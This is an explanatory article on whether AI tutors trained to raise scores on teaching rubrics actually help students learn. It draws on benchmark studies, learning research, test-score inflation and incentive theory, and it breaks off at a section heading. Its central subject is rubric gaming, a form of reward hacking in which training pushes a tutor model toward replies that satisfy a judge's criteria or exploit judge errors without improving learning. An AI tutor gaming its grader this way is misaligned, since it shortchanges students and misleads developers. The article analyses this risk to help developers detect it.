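# Do AI tutors trained to score well on teaching rubrics help students learn?

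## Teaching rubrics, training for a score, and what counts as learning

An AI tutor is a computer program that helps a student learn a subject through conversation. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system that writes by predicting what text is likely to come next. The direct way to find out whether one version of a tutor teaches better than another is to give each version to many students, wait, and then test the students without the tutor. This is slow and expensive, so developers often grade the tutor's writing instead. They draw up a rubric, a list of named criteria such as "does not reveal the answer", and a judge (a person or a second language model) decides whether a reply meets each one. The resulting score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, which here is learning.

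Developers first used rubric scores to compare finished tutors, but increasingly they also train tutors to score higher. It is unclear whether this training improves teaching or only produces text that fits the criteria. No published study appears to have randomly assigned students to either a tutor or its rubric-optimised version and then tested them without help, although trials of AI tutors in general have found both gains and losses.

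### Three rubrics and one reply

Rubrics vary in form, and the most uniform kind applies the same criteria to every reply. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) introduced MRBench, a set of 192 mathematics conversations that each stop where a student has made a mistake or become confused. Four annotators labelled 1,596 possible next replies on eight dimensions. Most of the replies came from seven language models and the rest from human tutors. Each dimension has three possible labels and one desired outcome, and a tutor's score on that dimension is the percentage of its replies that achieve the outcome.

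An invented example shows how the labels work. A student solving 3(x + 4) = 27 writes 3x + 4 = 27, then 3x = 23, and gets x = 23/3 instead of 5. The tutor replies, "You were right to deal with the brackets first. Look again at 3x + 4, though: the 3 outside multiplies everything inside. What should that line say?"

| MRBench dimension | What the annotator asks | Desired | The invented reply |
|---|---|---|---|
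| Mistake identification | Has the tutor recognised a mistake? | Yes | Yes |
| Mistake location | Does the reply point accurately to a genuine mistake and its place? | Yes | Yes, it quotes 3x + 4 |
| Revealing of the answer | Does the tutor reveal the final answer? | No | No |
| Providing guidance | Does the tutor offer correct and relevant help? | Yes | Yes, it states the rule |
| Actionability | Is it clear what the student should do next? | Yes | Yes, rewrite the line |
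| Coherence | Does the reply fit what the student wrote? | Yes | Yes |
| Tutor tone | Is it encouraging, neutral or offensive? | Encouraging | Encouraging |
| Human-likeness | Does it sound natural? | Yes | Yes |

The reply gets all eight marks whether the student then sees why the 3 has to multiply the 4 or just changes the 4 to 12 because the tutor pointed at it. Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that their labels cover single replies and not the effect of a dialogue on student learning.

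A second kind of rubric changes with every problem. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,490 samples from high-school science, mathematics and computing. In each, a model must adapt an explanation, assess a student's work or give a hint. Subject experts wrote an ideal response to each sample and derived between 3 and 39 pass-or-fail criteria from it, 15,220 in all. A critical criterion has a weight of 5, a minor one 1 and a serious fault −5. A reply's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets and the faults it contains, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

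In one example from Srinivasa and colleagues, a student is partway through calculating a mean and a standard deviation, and the model must offer a hint. The model loses five points for revealing the final answer, 2.74, and gains one for clear formatting. It gains five for explaining that the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so a hint that dealt only with the mean, an earlier step, would miss those five points.

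Criteria in the same style for the bracket mistake might look like this:

| Invented criterion | Weight | Triggered? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows that the 3 multiplies the 4 as well as the x | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains why, for instance by writing out three copies of x + 4 | 5 | No | 0 |
| Asks a guiding question | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Acknowledges that the later subtraction and division were correct | 1 | No | 0 |
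| Suggests checking the answer by substitution | 1 | No | 0 |
| Reveals that x = 5 | −5 | No | 0 |

The reply that had full marks on MRBench now scores 6 out of 13, or 46%. If it had also given away the answer, it would have scored 1. Making the reply longer is the quickest way to raise the score, since most of the missing points are for things the reply left out.

OpenAI's study mode, a version of ChatGPT with special teaching instructions, scored 46.94% on TutorBench, while GPT-5 without those instructions scored 55.33%. Srinivasa and colleagues found that study mode often gave a partial answer and then stopped to ask the student something. TutorBench can't credit this approach because it grades only a single reply. Study mode's complete answers also scored lower because they were more concise and met fewer criteria. Some were plainly worse, including one that called a wrong solution sound.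 The scores don't show which version a student would learn more from.

Google's rubric applies to whole conversations. For *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), the company's LearnLM Team had 189 educators play students in conversations with competing models. A pool of 206 educators and experts then rated the transcripts on 25 statements, using a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a "not applicable" option. The statements fall under five principles: managing cognitive load (the amount a student must hold in mind at once), inspiring active learning, deepening metacognition (students' awareness of their own thinking), stimulating curiosity, and adapting to the learner.

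Only some of the 25 statements can apply to one short reply. The invented reply would do well on clarity and encouraging feedback, but less well on whether the tutor "guides the student to discover their own mistakes", because it names both the faulty line and the rule. On MRBench, that same feature would earn a mark under mistake location. Training on MRBench would therefore push a tutor towards pointing out errors, while training on Google's item would push it towards letting students find them. Google's list also discourages both giving answers away too quickly and withholding information unproductively, so a rater has to decide what this particular student needed. That makes the rubric harder to satisfy with one fixed habit, and probably harder to apply consistently. The LearnLM Team treat it as an open question whether the qualities they measured improve learning outcomes, and call for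 randomised trials.

Other scores exist, the Pedagogical Adaptivity Index among them, but any score that a judge can compute can also become a target.

### Ways of pushing a tutor towards the rubric

The methods below are listed roughly in order of increasing optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the developer selects or trains outputs for a higher score. The order is only approximate because picking the best of a thousand replies can exert more pressure than brief training.

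The simplest method is to write the criteria into the prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the student's message, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Even ordinary benchmark results reflect some of this prompting. Srinivasa and colleagues told models in the hint task to guide the student "without giving away the full answer", which is close to the wording of a typical −5 criterion. They kept their prompts short to see how models tutor without elaborate instructions.

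A developer can also exploit the variation in a language model's replies to the same message. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n replies, the judge scores them all, and the student sees only the highest-scoring one. If a share p of replies would get full marks, the chance that at least one of n does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10% and n is 16, the chance is 81%.

Selecting the replies that a judge scores highest increases the share of overrated replies as well as the share of good ones. Suppose that 8 replies in 100 deserve full marks and another 2 get them only because the judge misread them. Without selection, a student sees a reply that deserves full marks 8% of the time and one that gets them by mistake 2% of the time. If the student instead sees the highest-scoring of 16 replies, with ties broken at random, those figures rise to about 65% and 16%. The tutor has improved a great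 deal, but replies with undeserved full marks have also become about eight times as common.

Fine-tuning on high-scoring replies makes the change permanent. The developer collects many replies, keeps those that score above a threshold and trains the model to write similar ones. Afterwards the model tends to write high-scoring replies on the first attempt, and the developer can repeat the process with the new model's replies. In each round, though, the model imitates replies that a model or person has already written.

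Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same student. It raises the probability of the higher-scoring reply relative to the lower-scoring one, so it also shows the model what to avoid. If the invented reply scored higher than a version that gave away x = 5, the pair would train the model to withhold the answer. Maurya and colleagues suggest using their data for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between outputs supply the training signal.

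Reinforcement learning usually presses hardest. The model writes a reply or a whole dialogue, the judge scores it, and the training procedure makes the choices behind above-average scores more likely. This can go on for thousands of rounds. A common form of the objective is to maximise

average rubric score − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's distribution of replies has moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. A small β allows more pressure. Because the model explores as it trains, it can arrive at high-scoring replies that appear in nobody's examples. On the invented criteria above, it might learn to attach praise for a correct step, an illustration and a suggestion to check the answer to every reply, for students who need them and for students who do not.

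### Performance during practice and learning afterwards

Whether such a change helps students depends on whether help means better learning or better performance. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on this distinction, which psychologists have long drawn. Learning is a relatively permanent change in behaviour or knowledge that supports retention (doing the task after a delay) and transfer (doing kinds of tasks one has not practised). Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and it fluctuates. One often changes without the other, and some conditions of practice improve one while harming the other.

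In one experiment in their review, people practised following a target with a joystick, some of them while another person physically guided their movements. The guided group did better during training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later, the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched. Earlier studies had found guidance beneficial, but they tested people after very short delays.

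Steering someone's hand is very different from giving a hint in algebra, so the experiment shows that help can have this effect but is weak evidence of how often a tutor's hints do. Soderstrom and Bjork also describe a study closer to school mathematics, though it varied the order of practice rather than the amount of help. Students practised finding the volumes of four kinds of solid. Those who practised one kind at a time solved more problems during practice than those who had the kinds mixed together, but the students with mixed practice did better on a test a week later.

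When the student working on the brackets problem writes 3x + 12 = 27 right after the tutor's reply, that is performance. Solving 4(y − 3) = 20 the following week without the tutor would be evidence of retention, and setting up and solving a word problem that needs the same rule would be evidence of transfer. Measuring retention or transfer requires an unaided test, which the student takes without the tutor and on questions the tutor has not seen.

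### What happens to a measure under pressure

A rubric might stop tracking learning once developers train on it. This follows from Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording. Among human tutors, for example, those who ask more questions may well have students who learn more, because a good tutor asks when something in the student's work prompts it. A model trained to ask questions can ask them regardless of the student's work, so the correlation may not hold for it.

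The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a quantitative indicator counts in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. This is known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to particular items on the final test. Campbell still thought such tests could be good indicators when teaching was normal and aimed at general competence.

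In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) measured the effect in a large, high-poverty urban school district. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test (Test C) until 1986, then switched to another (Test B). Scores were in grade equivalents, with 3.7 the national median for third-graders in spring. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 in the last year of Test C, fell to 3.7 when the district switched to Test B, and was back at about 4.3 by 1990. The researchers then gave Test C again to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, roughly four months of schooling below the 1986 median. On comparable norms, the gap between the two tests in 1990 was about six months.

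Koretz and colleagues checked whether pupils might have tried less hard on a test that did not count. They gave another sample a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same type, and the results were within a month of the official ones, so low effort cannot explain much of the gap. Pupils also took a specially written test that matched Test B in content but used other question formats. Even after the researchers adjusted for its difficulty, mathematics scores were seven months lower on it than on the district's test.

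The evidence for reading was weaker, since the median scores on Test B and Test C were almost the same in 1990. The findings were also preliminary and came from one grade in one district. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of the research on inflated scores, objects that the study named neither the district nor the tests. The researchers had promised confidentiality because districts feared the political consequences of taking part. The objection is fair in that outsiders cannot check the result, but it is not another explanation for the gap in mathematics.

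A tutor's rubric score is less direct evidence of learning than these school tests were. The pupils at least answered the questions on Test B themselves, whereas a rubric score measures the tutor's words and can rise without any student being present.

### When a higher score is rubric gaming

Suppose a developer trains the tutor until its reply to the bracket mistake scores 13 out of 13. The new reply confirms that the subtraction and division were correct, writes out three copies of x + 4, and suggests substituting the answer back into the equation. One group of students uses the old tutor and a comparable group uses the new one. Some weeks later, both groups take the same unaided test.

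The new group may do better, because the three copies gave them a reason for the rule. There may be no difference, because students skimmed the longer reply, corrected the line and moved on, as they had before. Or the new group may do worse, because the tutor now does the explaining and checking that students used to do. Rubric gaming is a rise in rubric score that brings no gain in learning, or a loss, so the second and third results count as gaming. The first does not, even if the score has doubled and learning has barely improved, although a developer would then have reason to doubt that raising the score further was worthwhile. Students' answers during the tutoring session may improve in all three cases, but this does not change the classification, because those answers show performance rather than learning.

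The definition does not require the model to intend anything. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, whatever the reason for their score. A reply may score well because of judge error, where the judge credits an item that the reply does not meet, for example by accepting a wrong explanation of the rule. It may also score well because of rubric omission, where something that matters has no item. None of the six invented criteria covers whether the student could have found the mistake alone, so even a perfectly accurate judge would give 13 out of 13 to a reply that took away that chance.

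## Checking whether the rubric score predicts learning

A developer can check whether rubric scores predict learning before training any tutor on the rubric. If the rubric captures what makes teaching work, then among tutors not yet trained on it, students should tend to learn more from those with higher scores. This check requires a range of tutors, a rubric score for each, and results from tests their students took without help.

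Rubric scores may predict learning among existing tutors but stop predicting it once tutors are trained to raise those scores, an example of Goodhart's law. If a study finds no relationship between scores and learning, the rubric may miss what matters, or the tutors may have been too similar, or the tests too noisy, for the study to detect one. Most of the evidence on AI tutors so far has one of these problems.

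### StudentBench

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) has both rubric scores and learning gains for a dozen AI tutors. The researchers measured how much people improved on questions from the GRE, a US admissions test for graduate school, after an hour with a tutor. They recruited participants through Handshake, a careers platform for students, and paid them $50 a session regardless of their results. The analysis covers 2,383 people with a median age of 21.

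Each participant took a 27-question pre-test in quantitative or verbal reasoning and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three hour-long activities. Most chatted by text with an AI tutor. Some had a video call with a human tutor, who had either written GRE questions professionally or taught the test for at least five years. A control group watched videos unrelated to the GRE. Everyone then took a post-test of new questions without help. Former GRE question writers had prepared two matched forms of each test, and the order of the forms varied between participants so that a difference in difficulty would not be mistaken for learning. The tutors saw the student's pre-test answers but never the post-test.

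Each section of the study had 13 AI tutors. They all used the same short prompts, which left the content, length and practice problems of the lessons up to the model.

After adjustment for pre-test scores, students with an AI tutor gained 6.15 percentage points more than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. Students with a human tutor gained 7.04 points more than the control group. In a direct comparison, students with an AI tutor were 0.58 points behind those with a human tutor (90% interval −2.18 to 1.03). This pooled result falls within the ±4.09-point margin that Northcutt and colleagues had chosen for equivalence.

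The evidence that AI tutoring was equivalent to human tutoring is weaker than the evidence that it beat no tutoring. Equivalence held for the quantitative section but not for the verbal one, where human tutors were about two points ahead. Only 140 sessions had a human tutor, and a simpler analysis that grouped those sessions by tutor did not establish equivalence in either section. Cambridge University Press & Assessment also found one-to-one human tuition more effective than AI teaching (*AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*).

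Two other features of the design matter more for judging a rubric. The post-test came directly after the tutoring, so the gains show what students could do unaided that day but don't measure retention. Also, no group worked through practice problems without a tutor, so some of the 6.15 points may come from the practice rather than from what the tutor wrote. If practice produced most of the gain, better dialogue could have made little difference.

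### Three teaching leaderboards beside the learning gains

Northcutt and colleagues also graded the AI tutors' teaching in three ways. For two of the leaderboards, 51 experienced GRE tutors completed 2,028 reviews comparing pairs of lesson plans that different models had written for the same student. Five of their questions were about planning, such as whether the plan chose relevant concepts and put the important ones early. Three were about whether the practice problems matched the student's errors, had a suitable difficulty and came with correct answers.

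The remaining leaderboard scores the conversations themselves using six automatic rules. Three require the tutor, at least once in a session, to respond to the student's message with a scaffolding cue (a phrase that supports the next step), ask for an explanation, and give a solution of 140 words or more after a student's reply. The other three require the tutor to ask the student to attempt a problem within its first five messages, invite a response in at least four messages, and check the student's reasoning at least twice. The tutor's score is the percentage of sessions that satisfy each rule, averaged across the six rules.

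Northcutt and colleagues report no test of whether any of these leaderboards predicts the learning gains. But readers can use their published figures to compare the conversation score with the gains across the 12 AI tutors that taught both sections. The gains below are adjusted for pre-test score, and each model's reasoning setting is in brackets.

| Tutor | Conversation score | Rank | Gain (points) | Rank |
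|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (high) | 88.7 | 1 | 12.6 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 (extra-high) | 87.0 | 2 | 16.0 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 (off) | 85.7 | 3 | 13.6 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 (medium) | 81.5 | 4 | 12.2 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 73.7 | 5 | 13.5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (off) | 72.8 | 6 | 13.0 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (medium) | 71.2 | 7 | 15.7 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B (high) | 71.0 | 8 | 13.1 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 68.8 | 9 | 15.4 | 3 |
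| Gemini 3.7 Flash (medium) | 68.2 | 10 | 14.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (low) | 66.3 | 11 | 14.3 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (low) | 65.7 | 12 | 12.1 | 12 |
| Human tutors | 60.7 | – | 14.9 | – |
| No tutoring | – | – | 7.8 | – |

Among the twelve AI tutors, the rank correlation between score and gain is −0.01, which is almost no relationship. The human tutors had the lowest conversation score, yet their students gained more than the students of nine of the AI tutors. That contrast is partly an artefact, because the humans spoke and the models typed. One scoring rule requires 140 words of worked solution in a single turn. People rarely say that much at once, and only 36% of the human sessions satisfied the rule.

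Anthropic's models, particularly Opus, did well on the two expert leaderboards, and the three Opus tutors came first, sixth and tenth in learning gains. Northcutt and colleagues note that models that ranked low on the teaching leaderboards still produced gains similar to those from human tutors.

The expert ratings did evidently reflect something real about the materials. Students could press a button to dispute the marking of a practice answer, and the tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred had fewer disputes (a rank correlation of 0.77 across 11 tutors). But GPT-5.4 mini's students disputed about 11% of the quantitative problems they answered, the highest rate for any tutor, and their gain was still within a point of the average.

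### How little a dozen tutors can show

The correlation of −0.01 is only weak evidence against the conversation rules, because the twelve tutors' gains varied little beyond what sampling error would produce. The gains have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and their confidence intervals imply that sampling error alone would produce one of about 1.2 points among twelve equally good tutors. Subtracting the variances (1.77 − 1.45 = 0.32) leaves a true standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points. There may be no true difference at all, since Northcutt and colleagues found no detectable difference in gains among the twelve (p = .755).

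If 0.6 points is right, a rubric that scored the tutors exactly in line with their true effects would correlate with the measured gains at only about √(0.32 / 1.77), or 0.43. With twelve tutors, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.6 to 0.6. The result could therefore have come from a perfect rubric or a useless one.

The twelve tutors come from four companies, and their conversation scores cluster by company, with no overlap between model families, so they provide less information than twelve independent tests of the rules would. Even if every tutor's effect on learning were known exactly, a developer would need about 190 independent tutors for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2.

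Every AI tutor satisfied two of the six rules in at least 99% of sessions, so those two can't distinguish between models. Northcutt and colleagues point out that the rules favour longer sessions and wordier tutors, because most of them check only whether something happened once or twice. They drew the rules from research on learning but did not validate them as predictors of learning.

Another part of StudentBench changed the instructions and kept the model, which is closer to what a developer would do. More detailed prompts told the tutor to ask for an attempt before giving hints, guide students to find their own mistakes, and request explanations. These instructions resemble rubric items. In an early pilot on quantitative questions with three models, students gained an average of 14.3 points when the tutor planned and taught with the short prompts and 8.9 points when it used the detailed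 ones. But in later groups with two other models, adjusted gains were 3.6 and 4.6 points higher with the detailed prompts.

No comparison within a single model was statistically significant. The later groups also took part at different times, and the detailed prompts contained other material, such as advice on pacing and test formats. So it is unknown whether the extra teaching instructions helped or harmed. Still, the pilot is a reason not to assume that a prompt with more good teaching advice is at least as good as a short one.

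In the quantitative sessions, among students with the same tutor and similar pre-test scores, each additional ten practice problems that a student got right at the first attempt was associated with 5.6 more points on the post-test. Students who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those whose tutor replied faster sent more messages. The pattern was not significant in the verbal section, and it came from an exploratory search through 276 tests. Ability may also explain part of it, since the 27-question pre-test measures ability imperfectly and able students get more practice problems right. None of the three leaderboards includes the amount of practice or the speed of reply. A tutor trained to write longer, more careful messages could reply more slowly and leave students with less practice, which could reduce learning if practice does cause the gains.

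### Evidence from two programming courses

Besides comparing whole tutors, researchers can look for a link within a single tutor. It gives different replies to different students, so they can check whether students who received one kind of reply did better later. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, using 14,637 replies to 203 students on a university course in artificial intelligence. The students used GPT-4o-mini for programming assignments over two semesters, with no instruction to the model beyond "You are a helpful assistant."

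Lee and colleagues graded each reply on a five-level scale of how much of the task it did for the student. From lowest to highest, the levels are offering no real help, prompting the student to think, giving a hint, explaining an approach, and supplying a complete solution. The scale measures what rubric items on answer leakage try to control, though it isn't a rubric score.

The course had three exams, which students took without the model. Lee and colleagues first predicted each exam score from the student's earlier results and the kinds of messages the student had sent. They then added the average level of help the student had received as a predictor. This explained an additional 2.1 percentage points of the variance in scores on the first exam, 1.1 on the second and 1.0 on the third, but none of these improvements was statistically significant. More help was associated with slightly higher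 scores on the first two exams and slightly lower scores on the third.

This result does not show that answer leakage is harmless. Complete solutions made up 55.2% of the replies and explanations another 40.3%, while only 43 replies were hints, so the comparison was almost entirely between students who received a lot of help and students who received slightly more. The model that graded the replies also blurred the difference between solutions and explanations. In a sample of 300 replies that two of the researchers labelled by hand, it mislabelled 57 complete solutions as explanations. The level of help also depended on what students asked for, so struggling students may have received more solutions. Testing a rubric item such as "does not reveal the answer" would require a tutor that sometimes withholds answers, preferably at random.

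In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) applied the eight dimensions of MRBench, an established rubric, to feedback on 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Two GPT-4 tutors wrote the feedback in different years. The later tutor had an extra step in which it identified the student's likely misconception from a list written by instructors. Students could rate each piece of feedback, and did so for about 38% of the submissions.

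The rubric barely predicted which feedback students would find helpful. A model based on the rubric dimensions and the semester had a pseudo-R² of 0.0048, where 0 means it predicts no better than a model without them. When Niousha and colleagues also accounted for how students had used the feedback, replies that offered correct and relevant guidance had about 1.4 times the odds of a helpful rating. Replies that identified the mistake had 0.6 times the odds, although both qualities are considered desirable in MRBench.

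Both tutors met each criterion between 88% and 100% of the time, so there was little variation in rubric scores to compare with learning. A developer who trains on MRBench would have the same problem once nearly every reply meets a criterion, because the score would no longer separate better replies from worse ones.

Niousha and colleagues propose also measuring what students do with the feedback, including the share of its sentences that influenced the student's next edit and the share of those sentences that the student applied correctly. They conclude that these measures are more strongly associated with perceived helpfulness than the rubric is. Both measures were statistically significant, while most rubric dimensions were not, but the model built on these measures had a pseudo-R² of 0.0047, practically the same as the rubric's.

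Another danger is that a tutor trained only on how often students use its feedback correctly could improve its score by giving answers away. With the earlier tutor, students correctly applied 67.8% of the suggestions they took up when the reply revealed the answer, and 50.9% when it did not. With the later tutor, the figures were 79.4% and 53.0%. Niousha and colleagues think students were copying.

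The study had no post-test, so these results provide no direct evidence about learning. Niousha and colleagues do not claim that perceived helpfulness reflects learning outcomes.

### What classroom observation scores predicted

Research on human teachers has much more data. For decades schools have judged teachers by having observers score their lessons against a list of criteria. The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, funded by the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, tested how well such scores correlated with pupils' progress in the 2009/10 and 2010/11 school years. Its January 2012 report, *Gathering Feedback for Teaching*, presented results from 7,491 videos of lessons by 1,333 teachers in six US school districts. About 900 trained raters scored the lessons using five observation instruments. On all five, teachers with higher scores had pupils who made larger gains on achievement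 tests.

However, the relationship was weak. In *The content, predictive power, and potential bias in five widely used teacher observation instruments*, Gill, Shoji and colleagues (2016) sorted the criteria of the five instruments into common dimensions and correlated teachers' scores on each dimension with their value-added, a statistical estimate of how much a teacher contributes to pupils' test gains after allowing for the pupils' earlier results and backgrounds. This estimate fluctuates from year to year, so Gill and colleagues adjusted the correlations to reflect the part that stays stable for each teacher.

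| Dimension of teaching | Correlation with stable value-added |
|---|---|
| Classroom management | 0.28 |
| Student intellectual engagement with content | 0.22 |
| Feedback and assessment | 0.20 |
| Supportive learning environment | 0.18 |
| Lesson structure and facilitation | 0.18 |
| Language and discourse | 0.14 |
| Content understanding | 0.13 |

All seven correlations are statistically significant, and their average is 0.19. A correlation of that size means the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in teachers' effects. Guarino and Stacy (2012), in *Review of Gathering Feedback for Teaching*, likewise described the relationship between the MET project's observation scores and value-added as positive but weak.

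The best predictor, classroom management, has no real counterpart in a chat with one student. The dimensions most like the items in a tutoring rubric, such as feedback, explanation of content and quality of discussion, range from 0.13 to 0.22. The observers also had an advantage over a judge who reads a single reply, because they watched pupils respond over a large part of a lesson.

An AI tutor should be easier to score than a human teacher in one respect, because a developer can have a judge score thousands of its replies, so that lucky and unlucky ones average out. A single observation was a poor guide to a teacher's usual practice, since consistent differences between teachers accounted for only 14% to 37% of the variation in scores, depending on the instrument. For one widely used instrument, the MET project needed four lessons, each scored by a different rater, to raise that share to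 67%. But averaging many scores doesn't correct errors that the judge makes every time or capture qualities that the rubric leaves out.

These correlations don't show that adopting the observed practices would make a teacher more effective. Teachers who ask good questions may also know their subject better, and that knowledge may be what helps their pupils. The teachers were also volunteers, and their scores had no consequences for them. The MET project warned that any measure "can become distorted in use" and advised school districts to keep checking that pupils of higher-scoring teachers made larger gains. A developer who trains an AI tutor on a rubric has the same reason to keep checking that higher scores go with larger gains.

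### What a weak link is worth

Even a weak link might be useful when selecting by score is cheap. Take best-of-n selection with 16 replies. Measure both the scores and the learning effects in standard deviations from their averages. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If score and effect have a correlation r and a straight-line relationship, the expected effect of the chosen reply is r times its expected score. With r = 0.2, the figure suggested by the classroom data,

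expected effect = 0.2 × 1.77 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations.

Measured in standard deviations, the highest-scoring reply exceeds the average by a fifth as much in its effect on learning as in its score. In about 36% of such selections, it would have a smaller effect than the average reply, compared with 50% if the judge chose at random. Choosing from more candidates increases the effect slowly. The highest-scoring of 1,000 replies would be 3.24 standard deviations above average in score and 0.65 above average in effect.

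The 0.35 is in standard deviations of the differences between replies, but education researchers usually report results in student standard deviations, which measure how much students differ from one another. Converting one to the other requires knowing how much the candidates differ in their effects on students. Nobody has measured this for single replies, but StudentBench gives a rough idea for whole tutors, so the conversion here assumes that the 16 candidates are 16 versions of a tutor. One student standard deviation of learning gain in StudentBench is about 16.3 percentage points.

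| Assumed standard deviation of tutors' true effects | The same in student standard deviations | Expected benefit of choosing the top scorer of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points (rough estimate from StudentBench) | 0.035 | 0.2 points, or 0.01 student standard deviations |
| 1.3 points (if none of the observed spread were noise) | 0.08 | 0.5 points, or 0.03 student standard deviations |
| 3.3 points (a deliberately generous assumption) | 0.20 | 1.2 points, or 0.07 student standard deviations |

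For comparison, having an AI tutor at all added 6.15 points, or 0.38 student standard deviations. On the generous assumption, choosing the top scorer adds about a third of a question on a 27-question test. Choosing the best reply at every turn of a conversation could add more if the benefits accumulate, but there is no data to estimate how much.

A benefit this small may still justify the cost of running a judge, particularly for a tutor with millions of users. But it would be wrong to describe a large rise in rubric score as a large improvement in teaching.

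The calculation also assumes that the 0.2 correlation applies to AI tutors as well as human teachers, and to the developer's rubric as well as the dimensions that classroom observers scored. StudentBench cannot confirm or rule this out. A more serious assumption is that the correlation still holds when replies are selected, or tutors trained, for high scores. The teachers in the MET project were not competing for high scores, so the correlation describes ordinary variation in teaching. The best of 16 ordinary replies still falls within that range, but the replies of a heavily trained tutor may not. If the correlation falls to zero among the highest-scoring replies, choosing between them by score does not improve learning. If it turns negative, the developer would do better to stop at a lower score.

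## Working out what a perfect score would look like

Before training a tutor, a developer can work out what the highest-scoring tutor would do. The developer can then often predict whether training will make higher rubric scores go with less learning.

### A tutor with one unit of effort

Suppose a tutor has one unit of effort for each reply. It puts a share v into visible marks of good teaching, such as praise, a question or a tidy list of steps. It puts the remaining 1 − v into adaptation, which means working out what this student has misunderstood and fitting the reply to it. The two compete for space because a reply can only be so long and a student will only read so much.

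The judge awards two points for a unit of visible marks, which are easy to spot, and one point for a unit of adaptation, which is harder to recognise:

rubric score = 2v + (1 − v) = 1 + v.

Students benefit from adaptation in proportion to how much of it they get. They also benefit from the visible marks, but with diminishing returns, because a first question helps more than a fifth:

learning = 1 − v + √v.

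| Share spent on visible marks (v) | Rubric score | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.21 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Score and learning rise together until v = 0.25, where the slope of the learning curve, 1/(2√v) − 1, reaches zero. Learning then falls from 1.25 back to 1 while the score climbs to 2. Students of the tutor with the perfect score learn no more than students of a tutor that ignores the visible marks.

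The correlation between tutors' scores on this rubric and their students' learning depends on the range of v. It is 0.88 for tutors spread evenly between v = 0 and v = 0.25, but −0.99 for tutors spread evenly between 0.25 and 1. If the existing tutors are in the lower range, a developer who tested the rubric before training could easily be reassured, because 0.88 is far above the 0.2 or so for classroom observation.

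Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. As long as the score is a weighted sum of v and 1 − v, its maximum is at v = 0 or v = 1, unless the weights are equal, in which case every tutor gets the same score. A cap would work. If tutors earned no extra credit for visible marks beyond v = 0.25, the best-scoring tutor would also be the best teacher. But the developer would need data on learning to know where to put the cap.

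The numbers are invented, and the result depends on a trade-off between earning visible marks and adapting to the student. The two don't always have to conflict, because a question can earn a mark and also reveal what the student is thinking, which makes the next reply easier to adapt.

### Paying teachers for test scores

Economists have studied the same problem in teachers' pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled an employer who wants several things from an employee but can measure only some of them. Their leading example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers paid this way would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to teach the basic skills on the test.

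In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. If the two compete for the teacher's time, a bonus for test results draws effort away from higher-order thinking, so the best bonus is smaller than it would be if basic skills were the only task. If effort on one task is a perfect substitute for effort on the other, and the school wants some of both, the best bonus is zero, however accurate the test is. If teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, a bonus for test results becomes more worthwhile.

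The case for a zero bonus depends on teachers doing some of both kinds of teaching anyway. The AI counterpart of a teacher with no bonus is the model before rubric training, which already adapts to students to some extent. A zero bonus corresponds to not training on the rubric, and a small bonus corresponds to light training that keeps the tutor close to that original model.

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes another version of the problem, in which the measure counts two activities equally but the employer values only one. He calls the worthless activity manipulation, and the employer gets more of it as the reward for the measure grows. In Atlanta, an investigation found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test, and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. Holmström nevertheless considers teaching to the test a bigger issue than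 cheating. A tutor's reply that gets credit for an item it does not meet is like a corrected answer sheet, and a more accurate judge would catch it. The same judge would not catch a reply that includes the praise, the question and the steps at the expense of adaptation, which is like teaching to the test.

### When more pressure is useless and when it is harmful

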